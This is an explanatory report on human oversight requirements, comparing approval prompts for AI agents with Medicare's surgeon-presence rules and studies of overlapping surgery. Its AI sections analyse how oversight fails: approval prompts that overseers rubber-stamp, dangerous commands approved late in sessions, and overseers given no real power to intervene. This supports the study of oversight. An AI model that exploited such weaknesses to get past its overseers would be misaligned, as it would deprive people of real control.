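# Human presence requirements for autonomous AI operations, and when they reduce harm

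## What can a rule requiring human presence ask for?

A human presence requirement obliges a particular person, the overseer, to be present at, watch over or stay on call for an operation that someone or something else carries out. Medicine has had such rules for decades, and governments and companies now write them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act by themselves. Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to keep room for human discretion, as cited in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024).

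Rules requiring human presence can impose very different duties. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays a surgeon who supervises a trainee only if the surgeon is in the operating room for the critical portions of the operation and immediately available for the rest, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*. A programmer using an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without direction at each one, may have to click "approve" on a prompt before the agent takes some actions. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

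The surgeon can see the patient, knows the operation and can take over the instruments, whereas the programmer sees a line of text, may not understand it, and can answer yes or no.

### Place, time and the harder demands

A rule can specify where overseers must be and for how long, how closely they must attend, how fast they must respond, what skills they need, what information they receive, and whether they may stop the operation or take it over. Requirements about place and time are the easiest to write down and probably the easiest to inspect.

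Even being present in a place can mean different things, though. For diagnostic tests on hospital outpatients, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hospital or CAH diagnostic services furnished to outpatients* (a CAH is a critical access hospital, a small rural one) sets three levels of supervision. Under general supervision, the doctor directs the work overall but need not be there. Under direct supervision, the doctor must be immediately available throughout but need not be in the room. Under personal supervision, the doctor must be in the room. A live video link, but not an audio-only link, now counts as presence for direct supervision, except for services that carry certain surgical billing codes.

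One rule can also combine several demands. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Medicare pays a doctor for directing up to four anaesthetics at once if the doctor examines each patient beforehand, prescribes the plan, takes part in person in its most demanding stages, checks on the patient at frequent intervals and remains physically present for emergencies. The rule covers place, time, competence and a supervision ratio (the number of operations one overseer covers at once) of at most 1:4. The requirement to check at "frequent intervals" is the closest to a demand for attention, but the rule doesn't specify the interval in minutes.

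Attention is hard to legislate because a person can sit in the right place without watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was in the vehicle to monitor it but was watching a television show on a phone, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions. The driver is only partly to blame. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander, and the oversight would then fail.

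An overseer who is "immediately available" is elsewhere but can take over soon enough to matter, and neither the surgical rule nor the diagnostic one specifies how many minutes that allows. The acceptable delay depends on how fast an error causes harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a factory robot milliseconds away from injuring a worker, where the overseer can help only by hitting the stop button on reflex, whereas an overseer may have days to correct a wrongly refused benefit claim.

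A rule can also cover what the overseer knows and is free to do. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, each with its own level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, that they could hardly check the outputs against individual cases, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In the United Kingdom, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and its External Advisory Group did not even have formal power to change how the algorithm was applied. Sterz and colleagues call such arrangements pseudo-options, because the person seems able to influence the system but cannot, as with a stop button that does not work.

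A person overseeing an AI agent needs an unusually large amount of information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person who approves an agent's actions has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, and keep the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions in mind. They also argue that current interfaces do not support this work; a bare yes-or-no prompt certainly does not.

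Motive is the hardest thing for a rule to require. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS holds that they had, in theory, the power and understanding to override them, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. A rule cannot make people care about the outcome, but it can remove a reason not to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in its idea of authority, which requires that people whose employers measure throughput be able to override the system without harming their careers.

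### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for oversight distinguish systems by what happens if the overseer does nothing. A system with a human in the loop waits for the person to act, while a system with a human on the loop acts without waiting, though the person may intervene.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applied the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" to robots that select targets and deliver force. An in-the-loop weapon does this only on a human command, while an on-the-loop weapon does it by itself under an operator who can override it. Legal scholars have since applied the terms to other fields. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. In machine learning, the phrase can also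 mean a person whose feedback trains the model. A programmer who answers an approval prompt is in the loop, and a surgeon who waits down the corridor while a trainee closes the wound is, in effect, on the loop.

In-the-loop control looks safer because the system stops, rather than continuing, if its overseer falls asleep. But waiting for approval causes delay, and overseers with a long queue can avoid it by approving everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, which decays into rubber-stamping under high volume. The system then does what it would have done alone, as it does when an on-the-loop overseer isn't watching. Human Rights Watch recognized this weakness in on-the-loop control. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its formal design, if the operator's supervision was so limited that the weapon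 was effectively out of the loop.

### Substantive and ceremonial requirements

A presence requirement is substantive if the operation causes less harm with the overseer than it would without one. It is ceremonial if people can comply with it fully while preventing little or no harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also puts practical effectiveness above the presence of a named reviewer, and holds that approval becomes largely a formality when the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time to assess it, authority, or a means of changing the outcome.

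To be substantive, a requirement only has to make the person and machine together cause less harm than the machine would alone, even if a skilled person working without the machine would cause less still. Gaube and colleagues also describe a more ambitious goal, "synergy", in which the two together do better than either would alone, but a substantive requirement need not achieve it. Whether a requirement is substantive depends as much on the setting as on the wording. A duty to review every output may be substantive in a clinic with ten cases a day but ceremonial in one with a thousand.

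A rule requiring human presence might serve a purpose even if it prevents no harm. Crootof and colleagues list other roles for the human, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and providing someone to hold accountable.

### Net harm prevented

A short formula expresses the comparison:

Net harm prevented = (dangerous errors) × (chance the overseer notices in time) × (chance the overseer then acts rightly and in time) × (harm averted per error) − (harm done by mistaken interventions)

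The first four terms multiply because each depends on the one before it. An error has to occur, the overseer has to notice it, and the chance of acting rightly applies only to errors the overseer has noticed. The action can then prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. A reviewer may release a wrongly chosen suspect, but only after the arrest.

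The subtraction accounts for overseers who interfere with operations that were going well. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless cues, and anyone doing this will raise some false alarms. Some harmful interventions are deliberate. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

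The numbers in this example are invented. An online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, but an employee must approve each one. In a month the agent proposes 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are dangerous errors that would cost $500 each. The employee notices 60% of the errors in time, and acts correctly and in time on 80% of those. The employee also blocks 200 proper refunds, each time doing $20 of harm.

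The employee therefore averts 100 × 0.60 × 0.80 × $500 = $24,000 of harm and causes 200 × $20 = $4,000. This reduces the month's total harm by $20,000, from $50,000 to $30,000, so the requirement is substantive. The table shows what happens if the employee notices less and nothing else changes.

| Errors noticed in time | Harm averted | Harm from wrong blocks | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
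| 60% | $24,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $4,000 | −$2,000 |

In all three rows the employee has answered every prompt and complied with the rule in full.

Whether the result stops at zero or falls below it depends on the wrong blocks, which the table holds constant. An employee who stops reading and approves everything blocks no refunds, proper or improper, so both sides of the subtraction are zero and the requirement only adds delay. The result is negative when the overseer has lost track of what is happening but keeps intervening.

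Because the terms multiply, a low value for one limits the gain from improving the others. Suppose the employee notices 5% of errors, and the shop installs a perfect cancel button that raises the chance of responding correctly to those errors from 80% to 100%. The shop gains $500. If it instead raised noticing by the same 20 percentage points, to 25%, it would gain $8,000.

Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar structure by philosophical argument. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the risk and of that action), self-control (the ability to choose the action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (the wish to do the job properly). Requiring all four conditions is like multiplying factors that are each either 0 or 1. The formula also allows values in between,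 which is consistent with their remark that effectiveness is a matter of degree.

These factors can be broken down further. Gaube and colleagues name five preconditions: the overseer must have the relevant information, detect the warning sign in it, interpret the sign correctly, be able to act, and have an intervention that is workable at that moment. They give no probabilities, but if each step succeeded 80% of the time given the one before (another invented figure), the overseer would stop only about 33% of errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

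Measured rates can be much worse. In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures combine noticing and acting, because a tester who saw the danger and clicked "approve" anyway counts as a miss. With the refund example's invented costs, the employee does net good only if the combined rate exceeds 8%, so an overseer with the testers' record would begin a session above that threshold and end it below. The figures call for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual, and because Anthropic published the results in support of replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

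A presence requirement may also increase the number of dangerous errors, which the formula treats as fixed. The EDPS warns that organisations may skimp on testing a system because they expect people to catch its faults. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. The providers relied on oncologists to spot the mistakes, but many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it. Where a presence requirement has this effect, comparing the overseen system with the same faulty system running alone overstates what the overseer achieves. If the refund shop tested its agent less because an employee would be checking, and errors doubled to 200, even the alert employee who notices 60% of them would leave $56,000 of harm. The better-tested agent would cause $50,000 of harm with nobody watching.

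## When must a surgeon be in the operating room?

The best-known American rule about a surgeon's presence in the operating room is a Medicare billing rule, section 415.172 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1996. It determines whether Medicare pays a senior doctor's fee for an operation in which a resident (a doctor still training in a specialty) takes part. It doesn't define its two most important terms, "critical portions" and "immediately available", so hospitals had to define them. A newspaper investigation in 2015 and a Senate inquiry in 2016 drew attention to the hospitals' definitions.

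### The Medicare rule, clause by clause

Under the rule's general condition, if a resident takes part in a service, Medicare pays the fee only if a teaching physician, the senior doctor responsible for the resident, is present during "the key portion". For surgery and other high-risk or complex procedures, clause (a)(1) sets a stricter test, requiring the teaching physician to be present during all critical portions and immediately available throughout.

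If an operation has two difficult stages with an hour of routine work between them, the surgeon has to be in the room for both stages. During that hour, the surgeon may leave the room but must be able to come back at once.

A sub-clause lets the surgeon be absent for the opening and closing of the surgical field, when a resident cuts down to the site of the operation and later stitches the wound. The Medicare Claims Processing Manual, which explains how to apply the rule, removes this exemption if the opening or closing is critical. Reopening a chest through scar tissue from an earlier operation might be critical.

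Another sub-clause requires the teaching physician to be present for the entire viewing during an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a tube with a camera into the body. URMC's *Teaching Physician Guidelines for Surgical Procedures* (2010), a compliance guide from the University of Rochester Medical Center, counts the viewing from the insertion of the endoscope to its removal. Watching on a monitor in another room does not qualify. A doctor beside the patient usually watches the same picture on a monitor, but can also take hold of the endoscope.

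The guide also requires the teaching physician to stay throughout any minor procedure that takes five minutes or less, such as a simple suture. Medicare can therefore require the physician to be present for a larger share of a simple suture than of a heart bypass.

Under subsection (b), the medical record must document that the teaching physician was present, and the physician's own note can be enough.

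The surgical clauses have the same wording in the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations as in the text that FindLaw, a legal reference site, lists as current in January 2025. By 2025 the general condition had gained an exception that lets teaching physicians at training sites outside metropolitan areas be present through live audio and video, but the surgery clause has no such wording.

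### Who is covered, and who decides

A surgeon who misses a critical portion of an operation loses the right to the Medicare fee. The rule doesn't make the operation unlawful or give anyone in the room the power to stop it. It covers only teaching settings, so it doesn't apply when a surgeon at a hospital without residents leaves an assistant to finish. It also doesn't apply when a surgeon moves between two privately insured patients, because the surgeon isn't billing Medicare for either.

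The concern with payment is clearest in the clause on office visits, which requires the teaching physician to be present for the part of the visit that determines the level of service billed. That part need not be the one most likely to go wrong. Medicare has good reason for this concern, because it also pays teaching hospitals towards the cost of training residents and would in effect pay twice if it gave a surgeon the full fee for an operation that a resident did alone. A rule against double payment can still prevent injuries, since many of the worst errors probably happen during the critical portions, but we shouldn't assume that it was designed to do so or that it does it well.

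The surgeon also decides which portions are critical. URMC's guide and the Medicare manual both state this explicitly, so the overseer determines how much of the operation he or she must attend. One argument for this is that the surgeon knows the patient and the resident, and a stage that is routine in one patient can be dangerous in another. But a surgeon with a second patient waiting also benefits from defining the critical portions narrowly, because the next operation can begin sooner.

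Few outsiders check that judgement. According to KFF Health News, hospitals decide whether to let surgeons run two operating rooms at once and are primarily responsible for policing the practice, which is believed to be most common in orthopaedics, cardiac surgery and neurosurgery.

### The dispute at Massachusetts General Hospital

Until October 2015, few people outside hospitals knew that some surgeons ran two operating rooms at once. That month, The Boston Globe's investigative team published *Clash in the Name of Care*, which described a long internal fight over the practice at Massachusetts General Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital.

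Dennis Burke, an orthopaedic surgeon there, led the opposition. In a March 2012 e-mail to the head of surgery, he wrote that physicians, administrators, booking clerks and nurses all knew that surgeons could do this, and that "the only person seemingly unaware of this practice is the patient" (quoted from the Globe's documents by Side Effects Public Media, 2015).

In a 2012 case, a man was left paralysed after spinal surgery and sued. *Concurrent Surgeries* reports his claim that the injury was partly due to the surgeon dividing his time between that operation and another patient's. The case reignited the argument inside the hospital, but there was no evidence that the double-booking led to the paralysis, according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2015).

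*Senate committee calls for ban on surgeons conducting simultaneous operations* (Saltzman and Abelson, 2016) reports that a small group of medical staff complained of at least 44 alleged problems between 2005 and 2015. In some, a surgeon running two rooms allegedly failed to respond to an urgent need in the second room, or never appeared and left the operation to a trainee. In others, patients allegedly lay under anaesthesia waiting for the surgeon to arrive from another room. Some patients suffered complications, though nobody could conclusively link them to the double-booking.

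The hospital disputed the importance or validity of almost every allegation. It said its internal studies had found no significant difference in complication rates between overlapping operations and others. It also argued that trainees and senior surgeons work as a team, and that sought-after specialists should spend their time on the parts of an operation that most need them.

The 44 allegations are more useful for describing how running two rooms might fail than for estimating how often it does, because they come without a count of the operations that went well. (Researchers have since compared outcomes directly, with conflicting early results.) A surgeon who doesn't answer an urgent call is not immediately available, whether or not the patient comes to harm. And a patient kept waiting under anaesthesia is worse off even if the surgeon is present for every critical minute, as the Medicare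 rule requires.

Massachusetts General dismissed Burke in 2015 after he gave the Globe medical records with identifying information removed. The hospital also limited the double-booking of some complex operations. Burke believed a surgeon should never be responsible for more than one operation at a time, a stricter rule than the hospital or Medicare imposed.

### Overlapping and concurrent operations

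The American College of Surgeons, the main professional body for US surgeons, responded in April 2016 by revising its *Statements on Principles* (2016). The revision separates two practices that people had often confused in the public debate. Operations are concurrent if the same surgeon is responsible for the critical portions of both and those portions coincide wholly or in part, which the College calls inappropriate. Operations are overlapping if they share some time but their critical portions do not coincide, and the College accepts this under certain conditions.

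In the more common kind of overlap, the surgeon has finished the critical portion of the first operation and does not expect to return. A qualified practitioner stays to close the wound while the surgeon starts on the next patient. In the less common and riskier kind, the surgeon leaves while the first operation still has critical work to come, and performs the critical portion of a second. Another attending surgeon (one who has finished training and can take full responsibility for a patient) must then be immediately available to the first room. The College holds that the patient needs to be told in both cases.

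The second kind is not concurrent as long as the first operation stays in a routine stage until the surgeon returns. But it makes no allowance for a routine stage that finishes sooner than expected. It also fits badly with the definition of overlapping operations at the end of the College's own statement, which describes a surgeon who has already completed the critical portions of the first operation. The Medicare manual appears stricter too, since it allows the teaching surgeon to become involved in a second operation once all the key portions of the first are complete. If a surgeon has three operations under way at once, Medicare treats the work as a supervisory service to the hospital and pays no surgeon's fee for any of them.

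In *The Evolving Story of Overlapping Surgery*, Mello and Livingston report general agreement that concurrent surgery is ethically unacceptable. The harder problem is keeping two overlapping surgeries from becoming concurrent during the day. In a hypothetical example, a surgeon has two hip replacements, and residents open and close for both patients.

| Stage | Patient A, as planned | Patient A, running late | Patient B, as planned |
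|---|---|---|---|
| Resident opens | 8:00–8:20 | 8:00–8:20 | 9:20–9:40 |
| Critical portion | 8:20–9:20 | 8:20–9:55 | 9:40–10:40 |
| Resident closes | 9:20–9:50 | 9:55–10:25 | 10:40–11:10 |

The operations are scheduled to overlap for 30 minutes, and the surgeon has 20 minutes between the two critical portions. If patient A's critical portion runs 35 minutes over and the second team still starts on schedule, the surgeon is needed in both rooms from 9:40 to 9:55.

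The surgeon could stay with patient A while patient B waits under anaesthesia, which staff at Massachusetts General complained about. Alternatively, the resident could begin the critical portion of B's operation alone, or the surgeon could leave A early.

The surgeon could also solve the problem on paper by deciding that A's critical portion ended at 9:40, when the implant was in place, and that the remaining checks were routine. The two operations would then count as overlapping rather than concurrent, so the surgeon could go to patient B and bill Medicare for both, although A's operation was no safer to leave than before. A rule that lets the surgeon define the critical portion can therefore prohibit or permit the same 15 minutes, depending on when the surgeon says that portion ended.

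A hospital could avoid most of this by refusing to anaesthetise the second patient until the surgeon has finished the critical portion of the first operation, though rooms and staff would sit idle as a result. Defenders of double-booking argue that running two rooms is efficient. Saltzman and Abelson report that Michael Mulholland, the chairman of surgery at the University of Michigan, disagreed. In his view, the practice makes the surgeons who get to do it more productive but is inefficient for everybody else, including the surgeons who lose operating-room time.

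### How hospitals filled the gaps

The College's statement is voluntary and leaves much of the detail to hospitals. The US Senate Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare, spent about nine months looking into how hospitals had handled that detail. Its staff published their report, *Concurrent and Overlapping Surgeries*, in December 2016.

The staff interviewed 20 hospital systems. Saltzman and Abelson report that the medical community, including these systems, was largely sceptical of the safety concerns at first, but that attitudes shifted during the inquiry. Seventeen of the 20 revised their policies or wrote new ones, and the other three were working on theirs. Written policies thus changed quickly under scrutiny from a powerful committee, but surgeons' movements between rooms may not have changed as much.

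The policies differed most on the meaning of "critical portions," the most important term. Of 17 that the staff examined, about a quarter did not define it and about half left the definition to the surgeon. Under roughly three-quarters of them, then, a nurse or administrator who thought a surgeon had left too early would have had no written standard to cite.

At the other extreme, one hospital had listed the critical portions for more than 1,000 procedure codes, the labels that identify operations for billing. For a hip replacement, such a definition might require the surgeon to stay while the team removes the worn joint, shapes the socket and thigh bone, fits the implant and checks that the new joint is stable, but let a resident make the first incision and the final stitches. Anyone in the room can see whether the implant is in, which is much easier to check than whether the surgeon has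 privately concluded that his or her judgement is no longer needed.

A list of critical steps is based on a typical patient, so it can miss complications. If the thigh bone cracks while the team is closing, for example, the operation becomes critical again during a step that is normally routine. The obvious compromise is to treat the list as a minimum, so that the surgeon may add to it for a difficult case but may not skip any of it because of a busy schedule.

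The committee recommended that hospitals identify the critical parts of each type of operation, explicitly ban concurrent surgery, and enforce the ban. James Rickert, president of the Society for Patient Centered Orthopedics, welcomed the push for definitions. Burke was disappointed and said the committee had not focused enough on the safety and ethics of one surgeon running two rooms.

*A Survey of Overlapping Surgery Policies at U.S. Hospitals* (2021) found that, more than four years after the Senate report, hospitals still varied widely in how they regulated the practice, including which parts of an operation they counted as critical. According to the survey, these choices affect how much independence trainees get and how efficiently surgeons work. A broad definition of "critical" keeps the senior surgeon in the room longer and may leave the resident with less to do alone.

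In the policies that the Senate staff reviewed, "immediately available" could mean anything from being able to arrive within five minutes to being on the hospital campus. Under the College's definition, the surgeon should be reachable by pager or other electronic means and "able to return immediately", which repeats the word being defined. The College asks each institution to define the term more completely.

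How quickly an overseer can step in could decide whether they are useful. A surgeon elsewhere on a large campus may have to cross several buildings, then scrub and put on a gown, before touching the patient. That delay may be acceptable if a resident wants advice on a stitch, but not if a major artery is bleeding.

Distance is also an incomplete measure. A surgeon operating in the next room can't leave if the patient there is at a dangerous stage, so a surgeon drinking coffee two floors down may reach the table sooner. A limit on response time is better than a limit on distance, provided it includes the time the surgeon needs to get free.

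The Senate report also suggested that hospitals authorise anaesthesiologists to cancel operations if surgeons violate the policy. An anaesthesiologist can see whether the surgeon is there and, unlike an auditor, can act before the patient is harmed. Medicare's own rule was seldom enforced, according to Saltzman and Abelson. But anaesthesiologists might find it awkward to halt a colleague's operation. The power would also be most useful before the first incision, because cancelling an operation halfway through could be more dangerous than continuing with the wrong surgeon.

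### The backup surgeon

The regulation requires the teaching physician to be immediately available throughout and doesn't mention a substitute. The Medicare manual adds a requirement for one, because a surgeon operating on one patient may be unable to leave. According to URMC, a teaching physician taking part in the critical portion of one operation must arrange for another qualified surgeon to be immediately available to the resident in the other room, and must name that surgeon in the record.

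The American College of Surgeons defines a backup surgeon as a qualified attending surgeon designated to cover an operation while the primary surgeon might be unable to. Designating someone matters because if everyone assumes that a senior surgeon will be around, there may be nobody free.

A surgeon named as backup may not be free to help. UCLA Health's *Overlapping Elective Surgical Procedures*, a policy for its Santa Monica hospital, requires the backup to be immediately available and not to take part in another operation during the overlap. Without the second condition, two surgeons operating in adjoining rooms could each name the other as backup. Each patient would have a backup on record, but neither surgeon would be able to come.

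Even an available backup is an imperfect substitute for the primary surgeon. The backup may never have met the patient and must first find out what has happened so far. More important, a backup comes only when called, so the resident has to recognise a problem, such as a nerve in danger, then admit to needing help and ask for it in time. In the formula for net harm prevented, a backup improves the chance of a right response, but the trainee, rather than the overseer, now has to do most of the noticing.

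The College has separate rules for unplanned absences. If the surgeon falls ill or must deal with a life-threatening emergency elsewhere in the hospital before the critical portion is over, a backup must be identified and come promptly. If several emergencies happen at once, one attending surgeon may oversee more than one operation until others arrive. These exceptions are reasonable because a dying patient might otherwise have no surgeon at all, but that reason does not apply to a second operation scheduled weeks in advance.

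### Supervision by live video

Medicare has meanwhile relaxed other presence requirements. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the program, made the live-video option for direct supervision permanent from 2026, according to its *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025). The change covers diagnostic tests, heart and lung rehabilitation, and various services that staff perform under a doctor's supervision.

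CMS excluded services with a global surgery indicator of 010 or 090. These codes mark procedures for which Medicare pays a single fee for the operation and related care over the following 10 or 90 days. The exclusion therefore covers minor procedures (the 10-day group) as well as major ones (the 90-day group).

Direct supervision never required the doctor to be in the room. For tests in a doctor's office, it traditionally required the doctor to be in the office suite and immediately available. The video option relaxes that on-site requirement. Video supervision may work nearly as well as having a doctor down the corridor if the staff mainly need answers to questions, but it is much worse if they may need physical help. A surgeon watching by video could see bleeding and tell the resident where to put the clamp, but could not apply it.

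CMS had temporarily let teaching physicians be present virtually when billing for services involving residents in all teaching settings, but it declined to extend that policy. It permanently allowed virtual presence only when the service itself is virtual, as when the patient, the resident and the teaching physician join a video appointment from three separate places. In that appointment, the teaching physician has the same access to the patient as the resident does. In an operating room, a teaching physician on video could not take over the instruments from the resident.

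In July 2026, CMS proposed loosening the condition slightly for 2027. A teaching physician could also supervise a telehealth visit virtually when either the physician or the resident is in the same place as the patient, according to *CMS Releases CY27 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* from the AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals. CMS announced the final 2027 rule on November 4, 2026, but the announcement emphasizes preventive care and duplicate billing and does not show that CMS adopted the change. The proposed change was about telehealth visits and would not let a surgeon supervise the critical portion of an operation from another room.

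## Are patients harmed when a surgeon runs two operations at once?

On average, patients whose surgeon runs two overlapping operations seem to do about as well as other patients, although the sickest may do worse. The dispute at Massachusetts General Hospital couldn't establish either point. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) reports that the hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements without admitting liability, but the lawsuits arose partly from Medicare's billing rule, so the sum is a poor measure of injury. Researchers have compared the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of operations with and without overlap, but they have rarely known whether the surgeon was in the room for the critical parts.

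### Four large comparisons

A 2019 study in the medical journal JAMA, by Eric Sun of Stanford, Anupam Jena of Harvard and colleagues, is one of the broadest comparisons of overlapping and non-overlapping surgery. They used an anaesthesia registry to find the start and end times of 66,430 operations at eight US medical centres, which let them compare a surgeon's overlapping operations with the same surgeon's other operations, according to Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe*. The operations were hip and knee replacements, spine surgery, brain surgery and coronary bypasses, which route blood around a blocked heart artery. In 8,224 of them, about 12%, the surgeon had another operation under way for at least an hour, or for the whole of a shorter operation.

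In hospital, 1.9% of patients whose operations overlapped died, compared with 1.6% of the others, and 12.8% had complications, compared with 11.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both, but the results don't rule out a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for deaths, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data, ran from 2 fewer to 7 more per 1,000 patients with overlapping operations. Those operations also took longer, averaging 204 minutes compared with 173.

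Some patients did significantly worse when their surgery overlapped with another. Among those already at high risk because of age or illness, 5.8% died with overlap and 4.7% without. Among bypass patients, 4.0% died with overlap and 2.2% without. Patient Safety Solutions' *Update on Overlapping Surgery* (2019), a newsletter openly critical of the practice, adds that 34.5% of bypass patients had complications with overlap and 30.2% without. The researchers had chosen both groups in advance, so they didn't find these differences by searching the data for bad results.

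Ravi, Pincus and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Increased Risk for Complications Following Hip Surgery*, found a larger effect in Ontario, Canada. They compared 960 hip fracture operations and 1,560 hip replacements that overlapped with another operation by more than 30 minutes with matched operations that did not. The matched operations had the same surgeon and hospital, and patients of the same sex and similar age. Over the next year, the overlapping group had infections, dislocations or repeat surgery at 1.85 times the rate of the matched group after hip fracture surgery, and at 1.79 times the rate after hip replacements. After hip fracture surgery, the odds of a complication rose by 7% for every extra 10 minutes of overlap. If that rate held steady, another hour of overlap would raise the odds by about 50% (1.07⁶ ≈ 1.50).

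Two other studies favoured overlap. *Safety of Overlapping Surgery at a High-volume Referral Center* (Hyder, Hanson and colleagues, 2017) matched 10,614 overlapping operations at the Mayo Clinic to 16,111 non-overlapping operations of the same types. The odds of dying in hospital were 2.14 times as high without overlap. A second registry, which followed patients for 30 days, showed no clear difference in deaths, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large increase or decrease. In Mayo Clinic's announcement, co-author Robert Cima called overlapping surgery "as practiced here" safe. The findings may not apply to other hospitals, according to the paper.

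*Safety of Overlapping Inpatient Orthopaedic Surgery* (Dy, Osei and colleagues, 2018) covers 14,135 operations at five US academic hospitals. Complications occurred within 30 days in 1.0% of overlapping operations and 1.8% of the others.

| Study | What counted as overlap | Follow-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | At least an hour, or all of a shorter operation | Until discharge | Deaths 1.9% with overlap, 1.6% without (not significant) |
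| Ravi and colleagues | More than 30 minutes | One year | Complications 1.85 times as frequent with overlap (fractures), 1.79 times (replacements) |
| Hyder and colleagues | One surgeon responsible for two procedures, critical portions not coinciding | Hospital stay; 30 days in second registry | Odds of death in hospital 2.14 times as high without overlap |
| Dy and colleagues | Any time with two incisions open | 30 days | Complications 1.0% with overlap, 1.8% without |

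### Different overlaps, different complications

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Dy and colleagues counted operations as overlapping if two incisions were open for even a minute, so 40% of their operations qualified, and half of those overlapped by 37 minutes or less. The Ontario study counted only overlaps of at least 30 minutes, and about 3% of operations qualified. Patient Safety Solutions describes another study, of a day-surgery centre, in which the median overlap was eight minutes. In that time a resident might close one wound while a colleague makes the next patient's incision, which is unlikely to injure many people.

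Counting only overlaps above a minimum length can also bias the results. Operations that go badly tend to last longer, and a longer operation is more likely to overlap with another by 30 minutes or an hour. Some of the extra risk in Ontario and some of the extra half hour in Sun's study could therefore reflect difficult operations causing long overlaps. This weakens the figure of 7% per 10 minutes, which otherwise looks like the best evidence that overlap itself causes harm.

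The studies also measured different complications. Sun and colleagues looked for blood clots, pneumonia, sepsis, strokes, heart attacks, and urinary and wound infections, but only until the patient went home. They would have missed a hip that dislocated six weeks later or an implant that became infected after six months. The Ontario study tracked those problems, which we would expect from a hurried or badly supervised hip operation, whereas pneumonia probably depends more on the patient's lungs than on who placed the implant.

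The studies also contain little information about who took over when the surgeon left. A good substitute could make the surgeon's absence nearly harmless. *Association of resident training with complication risk in total hip and knee arthroplasty* (2025) pooled nine studies with 51,442 patients and found complications 1.07 times as frequent when residents were involved, a difference that chance could explain. In *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of "Truly Autonomous" Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery* (2026), senior residents led 803 heart operations by themselves, and these went about as well as matched operations led by consultants, the British equivalent of attending surgeons. But a senior resident who is almost ready to practise alone is a very different substitute from a beginner, and Dy and colleagues had no reliable record of which was assisting.

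### Surgeons choose whom to double-book

At the Mayo Clinic, patients had less than half the odds of dying when their surgeon overlapped their operation with another. It is much more likely that surgeons double-booked the patients they expected to do well than that dividing their time made surgery safer. Hyder and colleagues adjusted for predicted risk, type of case and surgeon, but a surgeon may notice frailty that no registry records.

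Dy and colleagues' data show this selection. In the overlapping group, 71% of patients had planned admissions, compared with 53% of the others, and 6% were emergencies, compared with 23%. Fewer were severely ill on admission (12% compared with 17%), and about twice as many were having joint replacements, which had the lowest risk of any type of operation in the study.

After the researchers weighted the two groups to balance these differences, overlap was still associated with 39% lower odds of a complication. When they looked only at hip and knee replacements, the reduction shrank to 8%, and the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower odds to 55% higher. So most of the apparent benefit probably came from comparing different kinds of operation. Dy and colleagues attribute the lower risk to factors they couldn't measure reliably, such as the complexity of the case and the surgeon's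 experience.

A larger study has the same weakness. Pitts, Ponce and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, grouped 87,426 operations at one referral centre by the percentage of each that overlapped with another. Deaths became less frequent as overlap increased. Patient safety indicators, a standard set of hospital complications, occurred in 2.24% of operations without overlap and 1.69% of those with up to 25% overlap, but the rate then rose to 2.35% where more than 75% of the operation overlapped.

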